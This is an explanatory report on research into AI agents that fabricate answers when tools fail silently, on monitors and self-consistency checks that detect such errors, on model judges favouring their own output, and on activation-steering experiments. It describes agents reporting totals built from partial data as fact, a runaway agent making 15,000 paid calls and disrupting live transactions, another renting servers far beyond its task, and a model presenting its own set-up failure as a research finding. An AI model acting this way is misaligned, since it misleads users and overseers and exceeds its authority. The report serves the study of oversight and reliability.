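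*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) gives this example from a test in which the researchers deliberately broke agents' tools. Because they planted each fault and knew every correct answer, they could measure how often agents noticed that something was missing. Andon Labs, by contrast, often had to guess why a shop agent had gone wrong.

### How the test worked

The agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks. Each task needed a minimum of two to seven tool calls, such as querying a database and then doing a calculation. Every task had a known answer and another way to reach it when a tool failed.

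Each faulted run had one of nine kinds of fault. Three were temporary (a timeout, a network error and a locked database), and each retry had a 50% chance of success. The other six never cleared, so the agent had to find another way to get the data or report that it was unavailable.

Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents, running on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent did every task three times with each applicable fault, for a total of 2,100 runs with faults and no outside help.

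Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared the final answers with the correct ones. It graded an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. By this definition the $32,000 total counts as a fabrication, even though the agent didn't invent anything. The grades seem reliable, since two other models gave matching grades for 94% of a sample of 216 runs. When the same two models sorted these runs by type of behaviour, they agreed on only 67%.

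### Why a silent gap is worse than a refusal

Correct answers ranged from 18.9% of runs for Llama-3.1-8B to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4 also fabricated least, in 5.5% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often (62.9%) but fabricated in 19.0%, so an agent's success rate is a poor guide to what it does when it fails. The kind of fault mattered too:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
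|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, no error message | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Corrupted output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Access to a file refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command failed | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

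The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial data probably understates the problem, because in about a third of those runs the fault never triggered or had nothing to remove, for example when the result was a single row. If all the fabricated answers came from the remaining runs, the rate there was about 56%.

When an agent is denied access to a file, the error message becomes part of the text the model reads next, and the agent has no numbers to add up. A cut-off table still gives the agent numbers to add, with no sign that any are missing. Agents that were denied access reached the correct answer in only 6.6% of runs, but they usually avoided stating a false figure, and a person who learns that a file is locked can unlock it.

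Some agents can also unlock a locked file themselves. The test normally prevented this, but when Kaynar and colleagues allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on locked files rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. In a real company, however, someone may have locked the file on purpose.

The different faults could have affected different tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which the same tool failed at the same point and only the returned content changed. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% to zero. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell only from 37% to 33%, so a clear error message is of limited use to an agent that tends to ignore it.

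Agents can recover from bad data when later evidence contradicts it. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* describes an experiment that altered one important tool result in runs that had originally succeeded and left the results of all later calls unaltered. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. But an agent that adds up half a table and stops may never see contradicting evidence. In Kaynar and colleagues' runs where the agent received partial or corrupted data, it repeated the faulty call at most once 91% of the time, and repeating it would have returned equally bad data.

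When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without first writing out their reasoning, fabrication on partial data rose from 38% to 52%. The share of correct answers across all faults hardly changed, so reasoning mainly turned false answers into honest failures. An instruction never to fabricate values reduced fabrication overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%, but not on partial data, where it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats its table as complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

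Ordinary tools have similar gaps that nobody planted. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (2026), Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan checked 15 scientific databases and related tools that agents can use through a system called ToolUniverse. They confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but information was missing or misleading, most often because data or fields were absent. They tested only suspected problems, so the count doesn't show how common such gaps are. Their agent generally reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that results might have been cut off.

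### A monitor that recomputes the answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, which used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, together with ordinary code. Once an error message had appeared, Sonnet reviewed the agent's work after every step and could send it advice, up to five times per run. Before the agent submitted its final answer, the monitor also ran these checks:

1. Code looks for the answer's main figures in the tool results, and objects if none of them appears there.
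2. If the answer contains no figure to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. If the answer is a sum, average or count, code recomputes it from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before any objection under the first check, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
4. Sonnet checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

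If the agent had mistakenly written $23,000, the third check would have added up the rows, got $32,000 and flagged the mismatch. The agent could then have revised its answer once. An earlier version only prompted a model to judge whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Fabrication fell for every agent. The two Llama agents gained most in correct answers, from 19% to 39% and from 33% to 55%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 5.7 percentage points. Some of that loss may come from the recomputing code, which sometimes applied the wrong calculation for a task and rejected correct answers.

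The monitor called Sonnet 6.4 times per run on average, compared with 11 steps by the agent. These calls add a lot of work for a more expensive model. They also make the benefit harder to interpret, because Sonnet's advice may have helped the weaker agents solve the tasks, apart from any checking. The study did not test Sonnet alone on the tasks. If Sonnet does better alone than a weaker agent does with a monitor, a company might use Sonnet as the agent instead.

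With partial data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Sonnet's step-by-step review began only after an error message, and a cut-off table doesn't produce one. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, the monitor never acted. Recomputing the total doesn't help either, since the rows the agent received do add up to $32,000. Partial data caused about a third of fabricated answers without the monitor and almost half with it.

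### Clues that rows are missing

Catching the $32,000 error requires information from outside the retrieved rows. The most direct clue is the table's row count. If the table has 200 rows and the agent receives 100, separately asking the database for the number of rows would expose the gap. Counting the rows it received would not, just as the barcode scan at UCSF could not reveal a wrong order.

The agent could also compare the total with last month's. If last month's total was $47,000, the 32% fall is a good reason to check the data again. This comparison is less reliable than a row count, because it would miss a gap of five rows and raise a false alarm in a month when sales really fell by a third. But it works when no independent row count is available. The data may also contain clues, such as dates that stop halfway through the month, skipped invoice numbers, or a result of exactly 1,000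 rows, which suggests that the tool has a row limit.

Kaynar and colleagues did not test an instruction to make these comparisons. Such an instruction might work better than a general one to be honest, for the same reason that Claudius quoted more realistic prices when it had to look up costs first. Tool developers could make the comparisons easier by having tools return "100 of 200 rows", so that the agent can see that rows are missing.

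Software can also learn some of these checks from normal tool results. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a checker that learns simple rules, such as that a price is always positive or that one number always follows from another. When a result breaks a rule, the checker adds a warning and a list of other tools the agent could try. Across four models, this raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. The warning alone produced no measurable gain, so agents may also need to be told where else to look.

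The checker caught 79.6% of silent faults in the harder tasks and wrongly flagged 1.39% of normal results, or about one false alarm in every seven runs for an agent that makes 11 tool calls. These faults broke rules of the kind the checker could learn. Detection fell to 46% on faults based on real incidents, including some outside those rules. The checker can easily miss a cut-off table, because every remaining row may be valid.

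Agents could also be trained to notice missing rows. *PALADIN* (2025) reports that training agents to recover from tool failures raised their recovery rate from 33% to 90%, and that the improvement carried over to unfamiliar tools. Training examples for missing rows would have to include tables with rows missing and no error message. They would also have to include complete tables, or the agent might learn to doubt every table it reads.

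### A $50,000 bill from one corrupted value

An agent can also notice a fault and still respond absurdly. An unnamed financial-services company used an agent to investigate irregularities in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) reports that the agent repeatedly tried to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. The bill was about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions. The case comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published by Google Cloud. Pogorelec (2026) covered that report in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*.

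Each call cost about $3.33, so a check on individual calls would probably have found nothing unusual. As with the fly book's daily price increases, it was the accumulated result that was absurd. The agents in the study by Kaynar and colleagues could not keep accumulating calls like this because each had a limit of 20 steps. Of the runs in which an agent retried a failing call three or more times, 82.2% ended in honest failure. That category includes runs with no answer, so some of those agents may have reached the limit.

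A spending ceiling does the same for money. The table shows how much different limits would have saved, assuming the accounting agent spent $50,000 at a steady rate over one hour.

| Limit | When it stops the agent | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per task, checked before each call | after 7 seconds | $100 |
| $1,000 per task, checked before each call | after 72 seconds | $1,000 |
| Alert after five minutes, with an immediate response | after 5 minutes | about $4,200 |
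| Alert based on the next day's bill | too late | $50,000 |

The arrangement in the last row is common. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) explains that billing data at Amazon's cloud service can be up to 24 hours old, so budget alerts may arrive after the money is spent. In one case, an agent assigned to scan a hobbyists' computer network rented five large servers, then repeatedly duplicated the whole setup. Its owner found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30. Other users of the network thought a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

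A spending ceiling can be set without predicting how an agent will go wrong. But it can also stop a large job that is worth the money, so it works best when someone can quickly approve more spending. Setting a separate limit for each type of task works better than setting a single limit for everything.

Churchill also recommends that an agent stop and ask for help when it meets an error it cannot resolve, and that it propose changes to accounts instead of making them directly. Proposing changes would have protected the live transactions, though it would not have reduced the bill.

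Anomaly detection might stop a loop before it reaches the ceiling. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes detectors that learn the pattern of steps in healthy runs and check each new step in microseconds. They caught 71% of failures with a 5% limit on false alarms. Calling the same tool four times a second should be among the easier failures to detect. Adding up only half a table is probably harder to detect, because the agent takes much the same steps as one that reads the whole table.

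## Asking a model to check its own answer

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that used a stronger model than most of the agents it watched. Developers can avoid the expense of a stronger model by asking the model they already have the same question several times and comparing the answers, or by showing it an answer and asking whether it is right. Neither approach needs new training, but both depend on the same knowledge and habits that produced the answer.

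### Comparing several answers to one question

A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use these differences as a warning sign of confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when they asked a model what the drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one, although the instructions were identical.

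Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A language model sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group.
3. Software computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers spread. If the groups hold shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the semantic entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + ...).

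Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning. The groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of about 0.80 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). The entropy is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, and reaches its maximum of 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning.

The full version also weights each group by the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers. Counting alone performed about as well, and it works with models whose developers don't reveal those probabilities. Here are some possible results for the question about getting to a car wash 50 metres away:

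| Ten answers | Most common answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 drive | drive | 0 |
| 7 drive, 2 walk, 1 cycle | drive | 0.80 |
| 5 drive, 5 walk | tie | 0.69 |
| 7 walk, 2 drive, 1 cycle | walk | 0.80 |
| 10 walk | walk | 0 |

The score measures only disagreement, so it is the same whether the larger group is right or wrong. An even two-way split also counts as slightly less worrying than a 7–2–1 split, because it has fewer groups. A developer who cares mainly about how dominant the most common answer is could use that answer's share instead.

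### How well semantic entropy worked

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from 2023, using trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple maths questions. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which also rises when a model merely varies its wording, reached 0.691. A classifier trained on the models' activations reached 0.687, and it did worse on kinds of question absent from its training data.

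Grouping answers by meaning can also cause false alarms. When the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave October 1, 1998 and others only the year. The method put them in separate groups and flagged them as a confabulation, although all were right.

An agent that places orders would have a similar problem with numbers. Ten samples might include orders for 115, 120 and 124 eggs, which all reflect the same decision. The grouping step would need to treat these orders as equal, and all ten samples would then match on buying far too many eggs.

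These results are now a historical baseline, but researchers still use the method. Two benchmarks, *OpenHalDet* (2026) and *HalluScan* (2026), include it among the detectors they evaluate. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes successors that measure how similar two answers are instead of sorting answers into strict groups. That should help when answers differ only in precision, as with the BSkyB dates.

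### Voting and checking sentence by sentence

The name "self-consistency" comes from a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues, who used agreement to choose an answer, not to raise a warning. They had a model work through each problem several times and took the most common final answer. This helps when correct reasoning keeps leading to the same answer and mistakes lead to many different ones.

Voting always produces a winner, even when none of the answers is right. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example in which a model is asked for the capital of Canada four times and answers Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once. A vote would return Toronto, but the semantic entropy is 1.04 out of a possible 1.39 for four answers, a strong sign that the answer is unreliable.

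SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applies the idea to longer texts by comparing each sentence of an answer with other answers to the same prompt. This lets it flag one doubtful claim in an otherwise sound biography. To do the same with semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues had to split biographies into separate claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and ask the model those questions.

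*SelfCheck-Eval* describes a simpler check of this kind, which treats a word as suspicious if it and words very close to it in meaning rarely appear in the other samples. Suppose the answer and its comparison samples contain 1,000 words in total, 200 of them distinct. To estimate a word's probability, the check adds 1 to its count and divides by 1,200. A name that appears once in each of eleven texts gets 1%, while a date that appears once, only in the answer being checked, gets 0.17%. The date may be invented, or it may be a correct detail that the other samples left out.

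### When every answer is absurd

Comparing a model's answers with each other does not catch an absurd answer that it gives every time. If all ten samples give the answer that you should walk to the car wash, the vote is unanimous, the entropy is zero, and no sentence conflicts with the other samples. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned in training. *HalluScan* describes low semantic entropy as suggesting factual grounding, but this overstates what low entropy shows, because a model can be consistently wrong.

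Repeated sampling is less likely to expose an absurd answer the more consistently the model gives it. If the answer appears in 70% of responses, ten samples will all contain it only about 3% of the time. That chance rises to 35% if the answer appears in 90% of responses, and to 90% if it appears in 99%. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If a model is right 30% of the time and makes the same mistake otherwise, a vote among eleven answers will be right only 8% of the time.

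Errors are especially consistent when they come from missing information. An agent that receives half a table will report $32,000 no matter how many times it redoes the addition, and an agent that doesn't know the café has no stove may order eggs every time. Sampling is more promising for errors that appear in only some attempts, such as those the leading models make on Humanity's First Exam.

*From Tokens to Semantics* tries to catch some of the missed cases by looking at the probabilities of individual words in the sampled answers. A model may give substantial probability to other words even if it chooses the same one each time. But errors that a model makes consistently and with high probability remain difficult to detect.

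### Showing a model its own answer

Asking a model to review its answer directly could in principle catch a mistake it makes consistently, since the model might reject the answer when it reads it. Farquhar and colleagues compared this kind of review with their own method, semantic entropy. The model saw its main answer and ten sampled answers, then judged whether the main answer was true. It also saw examples with the correct judgements, but the review scored only 0.698, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy. The review improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller for today's much larger models.

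In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and researchers checked 150 claims from the biographies. Asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true was a less effective way to find false claims than asking it the underlying question again and comparing the answers. Variation in a model's answers can therefore reveal uncertainty that the model does not report when asked directly.

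*Self-[In]Correct* (Jiang et al., 2024) found that models were not reliably better at choosing the best of their own answers than at producing a good one. A model that doesn't know enough to solve a problem may also not know enough to recognise the solution.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a failure that occurred when the research group Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their limit on text length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities. That many empty answers should prompt anyone to check the set-up. But GPT-6 Astra had already noticed them and written about them, so asking it to reread its report might only have produced the same explanation.

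### Do models prefer their own work?

A model reviewing its own answer may also be biased towards it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models can recognise their own text and tend to rate it above other text, and that models better at recognising their text also favour it more. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that recent models in Epoch AI's follow-up test preferred their own output to better human work.

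A model that already prefers its own version is less likely to improve it, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants a model to decide when its work is good enough. None of the six models Hong tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

A model may rate its own answer highly because the answer is better, not because the model is biased. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different models rank the same medical answers, and reports that models rank their own answers higher than other models rank them. Physicians did not rate the answers, so some of these preferences may have been medically justified.

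A model that judges poorly can also seem biased towards its own answers. When it can't tell which answer is correct, it may choose its own wrong answer for reasons that would also lead it to choose another model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by using answers from models of similar ability. On a set of maths problems, the correction reduced Qwen2.5-72B's measured self-preference from 54.1% to 20.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 30.6% to slightly below zero. But on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still clearly preferred their own answers.

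Some models are biased against their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, of 20 models compared, eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down, and three showed no measurable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own output down the most. A model with this bias would miss fewer absurd outputs but probably reject more reasonable ones. Developers therefore have to measure the bias of the model they plan to use, preferably on answers whose quality they already know.

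### Giving the reviewer something new

Reviews work better when they add information that the first attempt lacked. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, cited in Theron's *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), concluded that self-correction succeeds mainly when reliable outside feedback is available. Tyen and colleagues (2024), also cited there, found that models could not locate their own reasoning errors but could correct them when told where the errors were.

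A tool can supply such feedback, as when the monitor in the previous section recomputed a total with code. A source can too, as when Claudius had to look up prices and then quoted more realistic ones. Even a fresh context may be enough, as when Wu and colleagues asked about an overlooked fact separately from the task. A harder test would be to show a model its own answer in a new conversation without hinting at what to look for.

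### Asking what an answer depends on

A model can also question itself before it commits to an answer. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested a procedure that uses only prompts. The model lists the information it needs to answer a question, then gives each piece a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the average is at least 0.9, the model answers using the pieces it has accepted. Otherwise it abstains.

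Eleven models were tested on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, they had to answer every question, and 13.1% of their answers were wrong. With the self-questioning procedure, they answered 87.6% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 8.9% of all the questions. The rate of wrong answers fell for every model.

Some of that improvement came from answering fewer questions. Declining the same number at random would have reduced wrong answers to about 11.5%, which accounts for 1.6 of the 4.2 percentage points. For GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models tested, wrong answers fell from 10.5% to 8.7%, while declining at random would have reduced them to about 9.6%.

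The procedure also held back many correct answers. A typical model declined roughly 100 questions, and it would have answered 69% of them correctly with ordinary reasoning. That is a reasonable trade if a wrong answer does much more harm than a referral. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, abstaining on these questions is better on average when each abstention has a penalty below about 0.31.

The confidence scores clustered together, which made them too coarse for fine adjustments. Raising the required average from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced the share of questions answered only from 94.5% to 93.7%. A developer who wanted to decline exactly 8% of questions would have had trouble finding a suitable threshold.

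The results were stronger on 300 ordinary factual questions that required short written answers. Across five models, wrong answers fell from 41.2% to 27.4% of all questions, and the models still answered 83% of them. Declining the same number of questions at random would have left about 34% wrong, so roughly half of the improvement came from choosing which questions to decline.

TruthfulQA is an interesting test for this method because a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it in every sample. Şenol did not run semantic entropy on the same questions, so it is unclear whether self-questioning catches errors that sampling misses. Self-questioning does take less computation, with three prompts per question instead of ten answers plus the comparisons between them.

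TruthfulQA's questions are about facts, not about what makes sense in a particular situation, so the benchmark doesn't show whether listing what an answer depends on would help an agent avoid absurd orders.

### Confidence while a model reasons

Checking an answer at the end may be too late if an early mistake has shaped the later steps. Some agent software therefore has the model state its confidence after each step, and goes back if that confidence drops. Theron tested whether stated confidence does drop when the model makes a mistake.

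Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at maths problems. After each step, they gave one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was correct. Theron then took the problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others, and had Claude Opus 5.5 locate the first mistake in each failed solution. This produced 2,017 attempts with a known first error. Theron checked 30 solutions by hand and agreed with Claude's choice of step in 28.

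The models' confidence barely changed when they made a mistake. At the step with the first mistake, average confidence ranged from 95.3% for Qwen2.5-7B to 99.9% for Phi-4. Llama-3.1-8B lowered its overall confidence by 10 points or more at 8.7% of its mistakes, and the other three models did so at fewer than 2% of theirs. Stated confidence scored between 0.500 and 0.561 at distinguishing wrong steps from correct ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

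Theron had selected problems that each model solved on 15% to 85% of its attempts, so its answers to the same problem necessarily varied. A self-consistency check would have revealed the models' uncertainty on every one of these problems, while the models kept reporting near-certainty.

Theron next cut off solutions just after a step and replaced the model's stated confidence with either 95% or 10%. The model, which had been told to re-examine its work if its overall confidence was below 50%, then continued. The table shows how often it reached the correct final answer.

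| Model | After a wrong step, at 95% and 10% confidence | After a correct step, at 95% and 10% confidence | Share of flags that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% and 38.0% | 89.8% and 84.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% and 32.5% | 76.2% and 53.4% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% and 9.4% | 69.3% and 58.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% and 38.5% | 90.3% and 81.2% | 20.5% |

A low number helped the models recover from mistakes, even though it didn't indicate what was wrong. But telling a model outright that the step contained an error led to a correct answer at most 43% of the time.

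Doubt also led the models to abandon correct work. The last column gives the share of an outside monitor's warnings that must be right for them to do more good than harm. If a warning raises the success rate by g after a wrong step and lowers it by l after a correct one, that share must exceed l / (g + l). For Llama, g is 15.9 points and l is 22.8, which gives 58.9%. A monitor whose warnings were right half the time would help Qwen and Phi-4 but make Llama and Mistral less accurate. The figure for Phi-4 is uncertain because it comes from only 25 problems, and the drop after correct steps could be due to chance.

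The four models are small and did not have the extensive reasoning training that leading models now receive, so larger models may detect more of their own mistakes. Theron also did not test whether the four models would have found their errors in a fresh conversation. If they would have, the problem is that a model partway through a solution tends to continue as though its last step were right; if not, the models were unable to recognise these mistakes.

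False alarms also add up over a long solution. A monitor that flags 5% of correct steps has a 23% chance of interrupting at least once in the first five steps, even if all five are correct.

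## A model that corrects itself after being pushed off topic

The small models that Theron tested reported near-certainty even as they made mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from 2024, sometimes corrects itself in the middle of an answer, at least when the mistake is glaring. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) altered the model's activations to push it towards an unrelated subject while it answered everyday questions. It usually drifted off topic, but in some answers it stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question, even though the push continued.

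An answer that drifts like this is absurd in context because its sentences are well formed and are unreasonable only as a response to the question. The researchers caused the drift themselves and could repeat it thousands of times. They also tried to train a smaller model to recover in the same way, which is a fairly direct test of whether training can teach a model to notice absurd output.

### How activation steering works

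A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, the activations, for every word. A concept usually corresponds to a direction, a pattern across many of these numbers. Activation steering adds that pattern to the list, which makes the model more likely to write about the concept. If the list had only three numbers, (2, −1, 3), and the direction for body positions were (1, 0, 2), steering with a strength of 4 would add (4, 0, 8) and produce (6, −1, 11). All later layers would then use the altered list.

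McKenzie and colleagues found their directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to rebuild each list of activations accurately by adding together as few directions as possible from a very large collection. This tends to produce directions that each stand for something recognisable, such as cooking terms. Researchers call these directions features. Software labels them, often unreliably.

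The test used 38 questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet. For each question, the researchers picked features at random, excluding those most active in a normal answer and those with abstract labels. They added the chosen feature at one layer for every word the model wrote. They tuned the strength for each feature, aiming for first attempts that averaged about 30 out of 100.

Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever the model being tested explicitly started again, and scored each attempt. An answer counted as a recovery if the last attempt scored higher than the first.

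*Endogenous Steering Resistance* (Hodgeson, 2026) describes a trial in which a model was asked how to calculate probability while a feature about human body positions pushed it off topic. The answer began by saying that the method depended "on the position of the bodies". After more about standing, sitting and lying, the model wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a proper explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still included a stray reference to Snell's law, a formula from optics, so Hodgeson overstates the recovery in saying that the model completely ignored the distraction after restarting.

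### How often the model recovered

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. About half of the restarts improved the answer, so the model recovered in 3.8% of steered answers. Four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, each recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers.

Some of the steered answers needed no correction. First attempts averaged 26 points and tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. If a good answer scores about 90 and a derailed one close to 0, roughly 70% were derailed, and the model restarted in about one in ten of those.

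Some of those nine may have returned to the question silently, which this method doesn't count, so smaller models may recover more often than reported. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader scoring method that would include silent recoveries, but dropped it because it counted recoveries where a human reader found none. Only one of the five models was large, so the study also can't separate the effect of size from differences in design and training.

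| Llama-3.3-70B | Restarted | Recovered | Share of restarts that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| Steered, and told to watch for drifting | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |
| Steered, with 26 selected features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| Steered, with 26 random features switched off | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |

The researchers told the model to stop and force itself to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. This instruction produced the largest change, making restarts about four times as common. The unsteered trials did not include it, so we don't know whether it would also make the model interrupt good answers. Naming the distracting subject and telling the model to ignore it helped less.

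A separate experiment tested ten steering strengths. The model restarted most often when steering was slightly weaker than in the main test. Below that level there was little to correct, and above it the model got stuck in repetitive nonsense. Restarts succeeded most often, 83% of the time, at an even lower strength than the one that produced the most restarts.

The 3.8% figure doesn't depend on the sparse autoencoder. The rate was 3.6% when the researchers steered with directions taken from the model's activations on random Wikipedia articles. But they chose layer 33 of 80 partly because recoveries were clearer there, so the rate could be lower at other layers.

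### Does the model notice the push or read the result?

A model could restart because something in its activations reveals the interference, or simply because it reads its own off-topic words. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues placed the beginnings of steered, off-topic answers in the model's own turn, as though it had just written them (a technique called prefilling), and let it continue without steering.

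The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of these answers, depending on the length of the prefilled text. With steering on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of answers to the same questions. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering makes one less likely. Steering also reduced the share of restarts that improved the answer, from about 95% to about half.

Even without steering, the model explicitly corrected at most about one in seven of these texts. Some were 2,000 characters long, enough for several paragraphs about the wrong subject. A person who started reading such an answer halfway through would hardly need to look for errors to notice the problem.

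Staying on topic after a restart is harder to explain, because the push continues with every word. One possibility is that the model simply continues whatever is in front of it, so a few on-topic sentences lead to more. The researchers tested this on 447 recoveries by comparing how well the steered model stayed on topic from three starting points:

| Starting point | Average score |
|---|---|
| No text | 8.7 |
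| On-topic text from an unsteered answer, as long as the model's correction | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may occur because the words of a correction keep the model on topic better than ordinary text does, because correcting engages other processes inside the model, or because the model uses the push as information about what to avoid.

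The comparison probably also favours the model's own corrections, which could explain part of the gap. An answer counted as a recovery only if its last attempt scored higher than its first, but the other two sets of continuations were not selected for success.

### The 26 features

To find the source of the restarts, the researchers paired each question with its own answer and then with an answer to a different question. They found 26 features that responded differently to the two sets. Switching these features off, by subtracting their contribution from the activations, cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a 25% reduction. Switching off random features that were equally active had no such effect, which is good evidence that the 26 features contribute to restarts.

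However, they do not respond only to off-topic text. About half responded at least as strongly to on-topic answers, and some seem to concern document structure or formatting. Three-quarters of the restarts still occurred without them.

The follow-up on 20 new questions is weak evidence. Recoveries fell from 5.0% to 3.8% with all 26 features turned off, but each figure comes from about 240 answers, so the difference is between about 12 recoveries and 9, which could easily be chance.

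### Training a smaller model to restart

McKenzie and colleagues next tried to teach the behaviour to Llama-3.1-8B, which had restarted in at most 1.2% of its steered answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write examples in which an assistant begins its answer off topic, admits the error and then answers properly. In one, the assistant is explaining how to add fractions but turns to Roman aqueducts, writes "Wait, that's not quite right", and goes on to common denominators.

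Imitating whole examples would also teach the model to wander off topic, so the researchers trained it only on the words from the admission onwards and supplied the off-topic part as text to read. They mixed these examples with ordinary good answers in nine proportions, from 10% to 90% corrections, and trained a separate version on each mixture. Then they retuned the steering for each version so that first attempts were equally difficult, and collected about 1,400 steered answers per version.

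The model restarted more often when its training data contained more corrections, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. Recoveries became more common only because there were more restarts.

McKenzie and colleagues offer two explanations. Training may have taught the model to output "wait" without teaching it the ability that makes a restart useful, or the continuing push may limit how good any second attempt can be.

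The results for the larger model suggest that steering is why many restarts did not help. At the usual steering strength, about half of the restarts helped, whether or not the researchers added an instruction or switched off features. The share went up to 83% when they weakened the steering and to about 95% when they removed it. A lack of knowledge is an unlikely cause, because the model had trained on correct answers to all 38 test questions and still did not recover more reliably.

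A direct test would be to have the trained 8B model continue off-topic text with steering turned off. If its restarts then succeeded nearly every time, that would mean the training worked better than it seemed. The study also doesn't report how often the trained versions restarted when nothing was wrong, which matters for practical use.

The researchers caution that they tested only one training recipe, with one small model, one source of examples and one way of hiding the off-topic text. They never trained the model while steering it, and they think doing so might make restarts more successful.

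### Noticing the push without resisting it

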